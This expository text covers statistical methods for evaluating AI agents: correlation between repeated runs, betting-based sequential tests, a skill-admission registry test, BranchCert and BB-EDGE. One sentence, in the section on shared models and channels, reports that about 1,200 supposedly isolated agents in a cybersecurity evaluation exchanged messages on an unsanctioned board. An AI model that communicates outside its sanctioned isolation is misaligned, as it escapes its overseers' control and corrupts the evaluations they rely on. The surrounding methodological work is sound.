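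Voice agents are among the least consistent. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on spoken service calls, such as rebooking a flight, with a simulated customer. The intraclass correlation for task completion was only 0.27 to 0.31. Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, which does not behave identically in each call. The benchmark's software checks each conversation and repeats those in which the customer strayed from its goal or misspoke. In a test with four agents, 12% of calls had to be repeated.

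*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports computer-use benchmark results at the other extreme. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. With partial credit included, 48 of the 50 tasks received the same score every time. The success counts give an intraclass correlation of about 0.93.

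The agent took different routes to the same result, so stored answers do not explain this consistency. On one spreadsheet task, its five successful runs used 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. The consistency depended on the setup, however. When Aggarwal and colleagues gave the agent a faster interface, screenshots sometimes arrived before the application had updated. Only 45 tasks then received identical scores, and the correlation fell to about 0.83. The standard result also covers only one agent, which scored close to the maximum.

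### What the correlation means for adding runs

For a claim about the task population, running each task more times can reduce the standard error to no less than √ρ times its single-run value, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated this limit for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. The models answered each problem five times under each of two prompts, without tools or intermediate steps. With the more detailed prompt, the median correlation was 0.74, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

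| Agents or models | Intraclass correlation | Largest possible cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agents, EVA-Bench | 0.27–0.31 | 44–48% |
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA level 3 | 0.30 | 45% |
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA level 1 | 0.56 | 25% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | about 0.6 | 23% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 3 | 0.63 | 21% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | about 0.7 | 16% |
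| Models without tools, programming problems (median) | 0.74 | 14% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 1 | 0.77 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | about 0.93 | 4% |

When runs of the same task are highly correlated, extra runs add little information about performance on new tasks, and the score on the fixed benchmark is already precise after one or two runs. Treating runs as independent is also most misleading in this case. Astra's 250 runs on 50 tasks, for example, are equivalent to only about 53 independent runs. When the correlation is low, extra runs improve both estimates, and an evaluator with a fixed benchmark needs them because any single score may be far off.

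Whether to spend money on runs or on tasks also depends on their prices. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, Zhou and colleagues show that the most economical number of runs per task is

R* = √(c × variance between runs / variance between tasks).

On their benchmark, the ratio of the two variances was about 0.28. If writing and checking a task costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives about five runs per task. For an agent with a correlation of 0.3, it gives about 15. Zhou and colleagues say repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a task costs as much as 3.5 runs, where R* reaches 1. But runs come in whole numbers, and a second run is worthwhile only when a task costs more than about seven runs.

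An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from one run per task, because a failure could come from a difficult task or an unlucky run. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task. In their data, a pilot on half of the problems estimated the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

### Correlation between configurations

An intraclass correlation can also describe groupings other than tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, in which an agent had to find and operate a specialized model. They varied five settings, including the time limit and how much information the agent received, and ran each of the resulting 432 configurations per task five times.

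In 42% of cases, the same configuration on the same task finished in some runs and ran out of time or otherwise failed to submit an answer in others. The share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task. Mixed results like these are common even when a configuration is fairly reliable, since one that finishes 90% of the time has a 41% chance of both finishing and failing at least once in five runs.

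Among finished runs, differences between configurations explained 39% of the variance in scores, or 46% if one leaves out runs that scored little better than a trivial answer. The rest came from repeating the same configuration. Here a high correlation is desirable, because the aim is to tell configurations apart and the correlation measures how well a single run does so. Averaging k runs raises this reliability to

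kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

so five runs raise it from 0.46 to 0.81. This fits the advice of Wiedmann and colleagues to use about five runs per configuration. It doesn't follow that five runs are enough for a claim about other tasks, since the study covers only four.

### Comparing pass^k with a power of the mean

If all runs were independent with the same success rate μ, the probability of k successes in a row, pass^k, would be μ^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) therefore proposes calculating pass^k − μ^k and treating a large positive gap as a sign of hidden correlation between runs. This works when the runs share some condition that changes their success rate p, because pass^k is then the average of p^k, which is greater than μ^k whenever p varies and k is at least 2.

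One such condition is the task's difficulty, which the paper itself lists alongside prompts and caches. Difficulty alone can produce a very large gap. In the earlier population with success rates of 90% on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, runs are independent once the task is fixed. Yet μ is 0.5 and

pass^5 = (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2 = 29.5%,

compared with 0.5⁵ = 3.1%. Measured agents show gaps of a similar kind.

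| Agent | Mean success rate | Mean to the fifth power | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 50% | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% |

For k = 2 and runs that are independent given the task, the gap is exactly the variance in success rates between tasks. Dividing it by μ(1 − μ) gives the intraclass correlation, ρ, so the diagnostic is another way to measure ρ. In the invented example, pass^2 is 0.41, so the gap is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.64, the same value as before. The diagnostic shows that an evaluator can't treat runs as independent evidence about the task population, but not whether anything besides task difficulty links them. The paper checked its inequality only in simulations.

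Comparing pairs of runs from the same day with pairs from different days, on the same tasks, would separate the effect of the day from that of task difficulty. In the earlier example, an agent solves a task 60% of the time on normal days and never on the one day in six when its provider is overloaded. Two runs both succeed with probability 5/6 × 0.6² = 30% if they are on the same day, and 0.5² = 25% if they are on different days. The task is equally difficult in both cases, so the difference must come from the day. Detecting a difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 1,200 pairs of each kind, which helps explain why such checks tend to be inconclusive.

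### Is there dependence beyond difficulty?

Zhou and colleagues looked for such dependence in the order of their runs. They had sent the five requests for each problem as part of one large batch job, numbered 1 to 5. If the provider had treated requests differently by position, success rates should have differed by number. The five rates were similar, ranging from 59.5% to 60.3% with one prompt and from 58.1% to 59.5% with the other.

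The second check used the 537 cases in which a model solved a problem in some runs but not in others. If neighboring requests influenced each other, runs with adjacent numbers should have agreed more often than runs further apart. Adjacent runs agreed slightly less often, 49.7% of the time compared with 51.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

These checks can rule out little. The numbers were only labels, and nobody outside the provider knows the order in which it processed the requests, so a change in the model over the hours of a batch job could have gone unnoticed. The checks also could not detect an influence that affected all five runs equally. For example, if the provider had returned one stored answer five times, the problem would have looked like one that the model always solves or always fails. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the time of each request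 or deliberately mixing the order.

The runs of Bjarnason and colleagues can also be used to check whether whole runs go well or badly. A server problem that affected many tasks in one run would make the total scores vary more than the noise on individual tasks predicts. For DeepSWE-preview, the correlation fitted from pass@5 and pass^5 predicts a standard deviation of about 1.3 or 1.4 points, and the standard deviation of the ten scores was 1.5. For Devstral-2, the predicted and observed values are both about 1.1. There is no sign of a large run-wide effect, though ten runs are too few to rule out a modest one. The computer-use results offer weak evidence of such an effect, because both of Astra's isolated failures occurred in the same run, which would happen by chance one time in five.

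Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the results of successive missions in their pipelines were correlated. Across 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, the largest correlation between neighboring missions was 0.055 in absolute value. Summing the correlations between missions up to ten apart gave a design effect of at most 1.15, so standard errors that assume independence would be at most about 7% too small. The shortfall could be larger if results drift slowly, because a correlation of only 0.007 produces a design effect of 1.14 over ten missions but about 8 if it persists over 500.

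### Shared models, graders and channels

Different agents may also fail together, especially if they use the same base model. In the main experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, one agent passed its work to a second in 18,000 missions, 6,000 for each of three model pairings. When both agents used Mistral Small, they both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. With models from different vendors, the figure was 79.5%. If the agents in that pairing had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would have been about 23%.

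The shared model explains only part of the overlap. Both agents faced the same mission, and the second worked from the first one's output, so a bad handoff could make both fail. The drop from 90.0% to 79.5% is better evidence of the model's effect, because the arrangement stayed the same. A further experiment with three workers supports this reading. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed only one worker's model, and the overlap between the other two, which always shared a model, stayed between 83% and 85%.

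Agreement between two agents built on the same model is weaker confirmation than it looks. When their failures overlap heavily, few tasks can separate them in a head-to-head comparison. For example, if at least one agent fails on 40% of tasks, and both fail on 90% of those, their results differ on only 4% of tasks, or 20 tasks in a benchmark of 500.

Runs may also be linked because the agents communicate. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

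A grader that changes during an evaluation affects every later score, even if the agents never interact. This is a particular risk when the grader is a language model that its provider can update without notice. Suppose an agent's true mean score is 0.5, and a more lenient grader raises the measured mean to 0.55. A betting test of the claim that the true mean is at most 0.5 would then tend to reject that claim wrongly after roughly 600 pass/fail tasks, if it used the best bet. As with a change in the model, comparing two agents side by side cancels the shift if it affects both equally.

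*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect such changes. Before the evaluation, the evaluator sets aside a fixed collection of human-scored answers. At regular intervals, the current grader rescores one of these answers, chosen at random, and an e-process tests whether the average distance between the grader's scores and the human scores has changed. The agent's performance can't affect these answers, so an alarm indicates that the grader has changed. A second e-process monitors the scores of new answers. If both raise an alarm close together, the method attributes the change to the grader, because the new scores are no longer trustworthy.

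Li tested this with two real changes to the grader. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash triggered the correct alarm in all 60 simulated evaluations. Switching to a stricter grading prompt also set off the monitor of new answers, and the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 evaluations. Errors can occur when the evaluator rescores the fixed answers too rarely, because the false evidence against the agent can then reach its threshold well before the evidence against the grader does. On a second dataset of text summaries, the stricter prompt shifted the scores more, and all 240 attributions were correct. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of the evaluations in which nothing had changed.

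## How can the test be repaired when new tasks can be drawn?

An evaluator who can draw new tasks can repair the test by averaging all the runs on each task into one score and betting once on that score, so that each task counts as one observation. If the evaluator draws each task at random from the population, its expected score under the null hypothesis is at most m regardless of the earlier scores, so the bet is fair. This holds however many runs the average contains and however closely they resemble each other.

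In the earlier extreme case, the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and each of ten tasks gets five runs. With λ = 0.5, betting on every run multiplied the wealth by an average of 1.645 per task. A single bet on the task's mean multiplies it by 1.25 if the task is solvable and by 0.75 if not. The average multiplier is 1, so the expected wealth after ten tasks is still 1.

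| Solvable tasks among ten | Probability | Wealth, one bet per run | Wealth, one bet per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | about 70,000 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 33 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 11.7% | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 145 | 1 |

With ten tasks, the wealth can no longer reach 20, whereas it did so 29% of the time when the test bet on every run. With unlimited tasks, the false positive rate is between 4% and 5%, the same as with one run per task.

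The results on a task must not influence how many runs that task gets. Suppose an evaluator stops after one run if it succeeds and otherwise adds a second. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the task's mean is then 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. The expected mean is therefore 0.625 instead of 0.5, so the bet is no longer fair. Results from earlier tasks can still be used to choose the number of runs on the next one.

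*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) applies the same rule to regression. The data arrive in clusters, such as all the visits of one customer, and the analyst updates the evidence only when a cluster is complete. The sample size is the number of clusters. The general version needs only ordinary regression estimates and clustered standard errors, so it also works for scores without an upper limit, such as cost or running time. However, its error guarantee is approximate and improves as clusters accumulate, while a bet on a score between 0 and 1 has an exact guarantee from the first task.

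### More tasks or more runs per task?

The extra runs are not wasted, because a less noisy score allows larger bets. Let v be the variance of a task's mean score and Δ the distance between the agent's true mean and m. With the best bet, the wealth reaches 1/α after roughly

2 log(1/α) × (v + Δ²) / Δ² tasks.

More runs per task reduce only the part of v that comes from variation between runs. The table applies the formula to an agent with a true success rate of 60%, tested against 50% at α = 0.05. With one run per task, the test requires about 150 tasks, whatever the intraclass correlation ρ.

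| ρ | Tasks with five runs each | Total runs | Five runs are cheaper than one if a new task costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69 | 345 | 2.4 runs |
| 0.5 | 92 | 460 | 5.4 runs |
| 0.7 | 115 | 575 | 12 runs |
| 0.9 | 138 | 690 | 47 runs |

If new tasks are freely available, as when a program generates them, the most efficient design is to run each task once. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that, under a fixed budget, every additional run on one task uses resources that could cover another. It still uses part of the budget for repeated runs to estimate how often they agree.

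A rough estimate of a task's cost is usually good enough. On the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, five runs per problem are optimal if a problem costs about as much as 88 runs. If a problem actually costs ten times that much, using five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than it would be with the best design. If it costs a tenth as much, the interval is 9% wider.

### Betting on paired differences

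To compare two agents, the evaluator runs both on each new task, averages each agent's runs, and takes the difference D between the two means. The evaluator then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λD/2, once per task. This tests the claim that the new agent is no better on average over the population of tasks. The test remains valid if the new agent is better at some kinds of task and worse at others, which is the case where betting on repeated runs failed.

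Whether pairing reduces the noise depends on the covariance between the two agents' scores:

variance of D = variance of new score + variance of old score − 2 × covariance.

Suppose both agents succeed 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and each runs once per task. If they ran on separate tasks, the difference between their results would have a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they run on the same tasks and the same half is hard for both, the covariance is 0.16 and pairing lowers the variance to 0.18. If the half that is hard for one is easy for the other, the covariance is −0.16 and pairing raises the variance to 0.82.

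In the first case, five runs per agent would lower the variance further, from 0.18 to 0.036, because the agents' success rates never differ and all the remaining noise comes from the runs. The relevant ρ for a paired test is the ρ of the differences, which is zero here.

Evaluators sometimes also give both agents the same random seed. Zhang points out that this changes the precision of the comparison only through the covariance of the agents' outputs. If two agents take different first steps, their runs may soon have little in common, even with the same seed. Pairing also does not always distinguish models that perform similarly. With paired comparisons on 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in a ranking of 16 models.

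Pairing also does not prevent bias when a comparison leaves out tasks because of something that happened during a run. Zhang shows that evaluators cannot measure the effect of opening a skill by counting only the tasks on which the agent opened it. Suppose an agent opens a useless skill in half of its runs, mostly those already going well. These runs succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, while runs without access to the skill succeed 50% of the time on every task. Counting only the runs in which the agent opened the skill makes it appear to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points.

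### How the skill-admission test works

The registry test by Chettupalli and Dingari, published in November 2026, combines these repairs. Its tasks come from a generator, a program that uses a random seed to produce as many variants of a problem as the test needs, each with an automatic answer check. The test has six steps.

1. The registry logs a hash of the skill, a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the text.
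2. The examiner chooses a secret number and logs a hash of it together with the test's settings, including the error rate and the maximum number of variants.
3. A public randomness service publishes a value that did not exist when the examiner made this commitment. The secret and the public value together determine the seed.
4. The agent attempts each variant with and without the skill, in identical environments and in random order. If there are several attempts, the examiner averages them.
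5. The examiner bets once on each variant's paired difference until the test admits the skill, stops for futility or reaches the maximum.
6. The examiner reveals the secret, and anyone can recompute the variants, scores and decision.

The author can't tailor the skill to variants that don't exist yet, and the examiner can't choose variants that favor the skill. The scheme still depends on an honest examiner, because if the examiner leaks the secret, the author can work out the variants once the public value appears.

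As in the earlier betting test, each variant multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X − m₀), where X = (1 + D)/2 and m₀ = (1 + δ)/2. Here δ is the improvement that the skill must exceed (zero in the live studies). Chettupalli and Dingari recommend dividing the starting wealth among many fixed bets. For a 5% test, about half is bet at λ = 1.5 and the rest at 1.12, 0.84 and smaller values. The wealth then reaches 20 after seven straight wins, whereas a single bet at λ = 0.5 needs 14 wins.

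The test handles futility by tracking a second wealth, from bets that the skill improves the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. Each variant multiplies this wealth by 1 − λ(X − 0.525), and the test rejects the skill when the wealth reaches 10. For a skill that never changes a result, X is always 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the multiplier is then 1.0125, so the test stops after 186 variants. If the margin were zero instead of 5 points, the wealth would stay constant for such a skill.

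The futility rule can't raise the false positive rate, because it only prevents admissions. In simulations, it reduced the average length of a test of a useless skill from 570 variants to 362. But with this rule, the test will often fail to admit a skill that helps by less than 5 points.

For the agent as served at the time, the paired differences are independent draws from one distribution if the seeds are unpredictable and never repeat, the two arms run in random order, and the examiner follows the earlier rules on caches and memory, counting order, and excluded runs.

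### What the live tests admitted

Chettupalli and Dingari ran the test on Claude Haiku 5.5 and on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. They wrote the skills for the first two task families themselves. In one family, the agent must find which client caused the most errors in a server log, and in the other, it must calculate revenue from a list of orders. Both depend on a company convention that cannot be worked out from the data but is explained in the helpful skill. The other skills came from public collections and covered APA-style references, news style, messages describing code changes, and mathematics.

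Most families also had a *placebo*, a text of similar length with general advice on the same activity, and some had a skill with wrong instructions. The mathematics placebo described general work habits. Here are the decisions and the number of variants each decision took, first for Haiku and then for Nemotron.

| Task family | Skill meant to help | Placebo | Wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
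| Server logs | admit, 28 / 29 | refuse, 209 / 232 | refuse, 150 / 111 |
| Order lists | admit, 52 / 50 | refuse, 209 / 168 | refuse, 26 / 18 |
| APA references | admit, 72 / 64 | refuse, 69 / not admitted by 600 | – |
| News style | admit, 13 / 16 | admit, 44 / 68 | – |
| Code-change messages | admit, 11 / 12 | refuse, 162 / 186 | – |
| Mathematics (three skills) | refuse, 48–161 / 46–139 | refuse, 144 / 62 | refuse, 29 / not admitted by 600 |

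These tests ran at stricter levels than 5%, mainly because a registry tests many skills and authors can resubmit them. The test of the log skill, for example, had a level of 0.24%, so its wealth had to reach 417. Haiku passed all 28 variants with the skill and none without it, so the wealth reached 1.25²⁸ = 517.

A version of the log placebo that contained the answers to 300 public examples also failed the test. The answers didn't help because the hidden variants came from new seeds. Haiku passed 12 variants with the answers and 12 without them.

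The tests were cheap. Testing the log and order families cost $2.33 and $3.69 with Haiku, and $9.95 for both with Nemotron. The study of published writing skills cost about $2.06, and the mathematics study cost $6.58. An earlier attempt on an existing benchmark of 87 tasks cost about $75 and admitted nothing. Technical failures left only 29 usable tasks, and the wealth ended at 2.25.

The admitted placebo is probably not a false positive. It contained none of the style rules that the checker graded, yet Haiku passed 9 of 44 variants with it and 1 without it, and Nemotron passed 8 of 68 with it and none without it. Chettupalli and Dingari suspect that advice about news writing prompted the models to apply conventions they had already learned. With the placebo, Haiku wrote "over" instead of "more than" in 12 of the 31 texts that called for "over"; without the placebo, it did so in none. The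 placebo did raise the success rate, which is all that the test certifies. A placebo that can't help would have to come from an unrelated activity.

Similarly, the wrong mathematics instructions raised Nemotron's success rate by 5.7 points. They told the model to trust short rules instead of long calculations, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit was 1% with them and 35% without. The test ended at 600 variants without admitting the skill, but that isn't evidence that the skill was useless. Resampling the same results suggests that admission would typically have taken about 1,200 variants.

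### When tasks come in families

One bet per task is still too many if the tasks come in groups. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 code repositories at random, takes ten bugs from each, and runs the agent five times on each bug. An agent that can use a repository's tools will probably fix several of its bugs, so one success makes another in the same repository more likely. For a claim about new repositories, the evaluator has to average the 50 runs within each repository and bet once on that average, so the 1,000 runs supply 20 observations.

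Betting once per block would also have restored the guarantee in Chettupalli and Dingari's simulation, where each block of ten tasks shared an effect, because the blocks were independent and the skill's average effect was zero. The software for *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* reports a running total of evidence over individual pairs of charts and a total over whole market episodes. The total over episodes serves as the test, while the total over pairs is only descriptive, though useful for planning a budget.

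Whether to bet on each task, each round of tasks, or each repository depends on the claim and on how the evaluator draws the tasks. If the claim concerns a fixed mix of 12 repositories, and the evaluator picks one of them at random for every new task, each task is a fresh draw from the mix and the evaluator can bet on it separately. If the evaluator instead takes one task from each repository in turn, it is predictable when an easy repository is coming, so the evaluator should bet on the average of each round of 12. If the claim extends to other repositories, the evaluator must draw new ones and bet once on each.

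Betting on each family's average gives every family the same weight, no matter how many tasks it contains. An evaluator who wants large families to have more weight can draw each family with probability proportional to its size.

### Are generated variants too much alike?

Several hundred server logs from one generator count as several hundred tasks for a claim about that generator, because each log is a fresh draw. But they all pose essentially the same problem, so they belong to one family and are a single observation for a claim about other work. For example, a skill that raises the success rate by 20 points in half of all families and lowers it by 20 points in the other half has no effect on average, but a long enough test in one randomly chosen family would still admit it about half the time.

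The live results give little reason to expect a skill's benefit to carry over from one family of tasks to another. Chettupalli and Dingari chose three published writing skills whose rules a program could check, built the tasks around those rules, and found that all three skills helped. For mathematics, they used a generator that Google DeepMind had built for other purposes, and all three published skills lowered the success rate, by 3 to 20 points. Each skill was tested on only one family, so the contrast doesn't show how much any one skill's effect varies. Chettupalli and Dingari acknowledge this limit, writing that a certificate covers "lift on that generator only".

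A broader claim would require many generators. Suppose a skill improved the success rate by exactly 20 points in every family. Even the largest possible bet, λ = 2, would multiply the wealth by only 1.2 per family, so reaching 20 would take at least 17 families. A 10-point improvement would take at least 32. Running the variants costs little, less than half a cent per pair of runs for Haiku on the server logs, so most of the cost would come from building the families.

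## How can a test stop early on a fixed set of tasks?

Most public benchmarks have a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator can still stop before running all of them, but the claim then covers only one finite table of scores, with a row for each agent and a column for each task, rather than a wider supply of tasks. The evaluator treats every score in the table as a fixed number, even before observing it. The only randomness is the order in which they observe the scores, which they set by shuffling the tasks.

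### Drawing tasks without replacement

Suppose that a benchmark has ten tasks and the null hypothesis is that an agent solves at most five of them. The evaluator runs the tasks in random order and never repeats one. The first run succeeds with probability at most 5/10. If the first three runs all succeed, at most two of the seven remaining tasks are solvable, so the fourth run succeeds with probability at most 2/7. In general, if the N scores in the table add up to m and the first t − 1 of them add up to S, the expected value of the next score is

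ν_t = (m − S) / (N − t + 1).

This is the remaining total divided by the number of unread tasks, because each unread task is equally likely to come next.

The evaluator therefore bets against ν_t instead of a constant and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X − ν_t). With a positive λ, the multiplier averages 1 if the total is m and less than 1 if the total is lower. This holds whatever the earlier results were, so Ville's inequality applies as before.

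A bet against a constant 0.5 would not always be fair. If the first five runs fail, all five remaining tasks may be solvable, in which case the next run is certain to succeed. The adjustment also makes the test faster. With λ = 0.5, five straight successes bring the wealth to 4.0, compared with 3.1 for the constant bet. A sixth success disproves the null hypothesis outright.

Dependence between tasks does not invalidate this test. In the earlier example where one coin flip decides every task, if the coin lands heads, the table contains only wins, so the claim that the new agent leads in this table is correct.

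### What the unread scores can still change

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program writes several edited versions of itself, the *candidates*. It compares them with its current version, the *parent*, on a fixed set of tasks and keeps at most one candidate. The paper's method, BranchCert, reads pass/fail scores from a table one at a time and stops once it can decide which candidate, if any, to keep.

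Sometimes the scores read so far settle the matter with certainty. An unread candidate score can add at most 1 to the candidate's lead, and an unread parent score can subtract at most 1. If R is the candidate's number of successes so far minus the parent's, the final difference lies between

R − (number of unread parent scores) and R + (number of unread candidate scores).

For example, suppose there are ten tasks, both programs have run on six, and the candidate is ahead by three. The final difference will be between −1 and 7, so the candidate could still finish behind. If both programs had run on eight tasks and the lead were the same, the final difference would be between 1 and 5, so the candidate would be certain to finish ahead.

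Reading only the parent's scores can also narrow the range. If the evaluator has read the scores on six tasks, then runs the parent on the other four and it solves three, the range narrows from between −1 and 7 to between 0 and 4. The same four scores also narrow the range for every other candidate.

BranchCert accepts a named candidate, concludes that none is good enough, or reports that the round is undecided because the budget has run out. If the round is undecided, the program keeps the parent. A candidate may have to meet several requirements at once, such as a gain of 2 percentage points on mathematics problems and a loss of at most 2 points on general knowledge questions.

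### A shared order and predictions from earlier scores

The exact bounds allow every unread score to take its worst possible value, so reaching a decision usually requires reading a large part of the table. To decide sooner, BranchCert runs all the candidates through the tasks in one shared random order and bets on the paired differences. As in a confidence sequence, it tests each possible final total of these differences separately and discards a total once the wealth from betting against it grows large enough. With eight candidates, two requirements and α = 0.05, the wealth must reach 320 to discard a low total and 80 to discard a high one. The probabilities of wrongly accepting a candidate and of wrongly concluding that none is good enough are then each at most 2.5%.

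Because the order is shared, the evaluator needs to measure each parent score only once, which matters most when there are many candidates. In one comparison with ten candidates per round, measuring the parent's score again for each candidate would have raised the number of evaluations from 38% of a full table to 88%.

A second version of BranchCert also uses scores from earlier rounds. Suppose that three of four earlier programs solved a task and the average success rate on all tasks is 80%. The method pulls the task's success rate slightly toward the average, as if two more programs had scored 0.8 on it, and predicts that a new candidate will succeed with probability

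(3 + 2 × 0.8) / (4 + 2) = 0.77.

If the parent solved the task, the predicted difference is 0.77 − 1 = −0.23. The method then bets on the actual difference minus the predicted one. Because it fixes all predictions before shuffling the tasks, it can compute the average of the remaining predictions and subtract it from ν_t. This keeps the bets fair however bad the predictions are.

Good predictions of the scores leave less unexplained variation, so the test finishes sooner. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, perfect predictions would have reduced the number of scores the test read by 45%, while predictions with the wrong sign on every task increased it by 6%.

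### How much of the table BranchCert reads

In the main experiment, the model Qwen3.5-9B went through six self-improvement loops of eight rounds each, rewriting its own system prompt (the instructions it receives before each task). Each round tested eight candidate prompts and their parent on 1,500 mathematics problems and 1,500 general knowledge questions, which produced 27,000 scores. Wang and colleagues recorded all the scores and then replayed each round in eight random orders.

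The paper also evaluated the method on HELM Lite, a public collection of tests with published answers from 95 models. Here the candidates were the ten models closest in accuracy to the parent model.

| Method | Scores read, self-improvement loops | Scores read, HELM Lite | Wrong verdicts, HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 39.9% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Bets in random order | 23.2% | 38.2% | 0.5% |
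| Bets in random order, with predictions | 19.4% | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| Bets in a fixed order | – | 27.7% | 20.8% |

None of the methods in the table reached a wrong verdict on the six loops. This is limited evidence, because 41 of the 48 rounds contained no acceptable candidate, and errors are rare when candidates fall well short of the requirement. Wang and colleagues therefore also edited the tables so that the candidates were right at the requirement. At α = 0.05, the version with predictions wrongly rejected all candidates in 0.97% of these replays and wrongly accepted a candidate in 0.14%, both within the limit of 2.5%.

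The last row of the table shows why the shuffle is essential. Without it, the first tasks may not resemble the rest, and the test can stop early with the wrong answer. Deciding from only a few tasks is even worse. A common rule accepts the first candidate that beats the parent on three randomly chosen tasks. When combined with a similarly small check for losses on the general knowledge questions, this rule accepted an inadequate candidate 58% of the time on the recorded loops.

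### One table is one set of runs

BranchCert stores only the first result for each agent and task in the table and treats it as the score, even if another run would turn out differently. Its verdict applies only to this table, a narrower claim than one about average performance on a fixed benchmark.

Suppose a new agent and an old one each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. In a table with one run per agent and task, the new agent will lead by five or more tasks 26% of the time. A certificate for that lead would be correct about the table, even though the agents are equally good.

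Wang and colleagues reran one complete round twice, with the model's temperature at zero. Almost 5% of the scores changed each time. One candidate that was close to the requirement in the original table fell below it in both reruns, while another met it in all three runs.

Two conditions follow for agents with variable results. A score must not depend on when the evaluator reads it, which rules out agents that carry notes from one task to the next and servers whose answers change with the batch. The evaluator must also reuse the parent's stored scores instead of mixing them with new ones. When Wang and colleagues paired old parent scores with a new table, about 50 stored scores were out of date, and a built-in check halted 255 of 256 replays.

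An evaluator can make the table more stable by running each task several times and storing the majority result. If one run in 5.5 gives the minority result and the runs are independent, a table of 40 scores needs 17 runs per score to keep the chance of any wrong entry below 5%. In an audit by Wang and colleagues, the runs were not independent. Eleven of 160 scores varied between runs, and in all eleven the first run disagreed with the majority, which would almost never happen with independent runs. Storing the majority result also changes what the score measures, since an agent that solves every task 60% of the time would score close to 100% with enough runs.

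### Repeating the whole benchmark

An evaluator needs repeated runs to make a claim about average performance on a fixed benchmark. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called BB-EDGE. The evaluator collects data in *replicates*. In each replicate, every model attempts every task once. The evaluator can look at the results after each complete replicate and decide whether to stop.

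The earlier test became invalid when runs were repeated on randomly drawn tasks, because a favorable draw could be counted as new evidence on each run. Here every replicate contains all the tasks, so there is no random draw to cause this error.

The simplest test would bet once per replicate, on the difference between two models' mean scores. To gain more evidence from each replicate, BB-EDGE divides the benchmark into blocks, such as the turns of one conversation or the steps of one agent run. Results may depend on each other in any way within a block but must be independent across blocks. The evaluator must choose the blocks before seeing any results.

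For block j, let Y_j be the average of (1 + D)/2, where D is the new model's score minus the old one's. If the null hypothesis is that the new model is no better on average, a replicate multiplies the wealth by

exp( Σ_j [ λ_j (Y_j − 0.5) − ψ(λ_j)(Y_j − Ŷ_j)² ] ), with ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ.

Here Ŷ_j is a prediction of Y_j from earlier replicates. The first term raises the multiplier when there is a lead, and the second is a penalty that keeps the expected multiplier at or below 1. The penalty is small if a block's results are predictable.

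The bets λ_j must be proportional to the sizes of the blocks. Suppose the new model is 20 points better on one half of the benchmark and 20 points worse on the other. The models are equally good overall, so equal bets on the two halves should cancel out, and they do. Betting twice as much on the first half would falsely make the new model look better overall. Gao and colleagues prove that only proportional bets avoid this problem for every pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

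BB-EDGE limits the probability that a leaderboard ever falsely claims that one model beats another. With α = 0.05, this probability is at most 5% across all pairs of models and all replicates combined.

The guarantee requires both replicates and blocks to be independent. Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can verify this independence from the scores alone, and that different random seeds don't ensure it if runs share a cache or the state of a provider's server. An evaluator who can't justify independent blocks has to treat the whole replicate as one block. Gao and colleagues leave a method that handles both varying task effects and dependence between individual tasks to future work.

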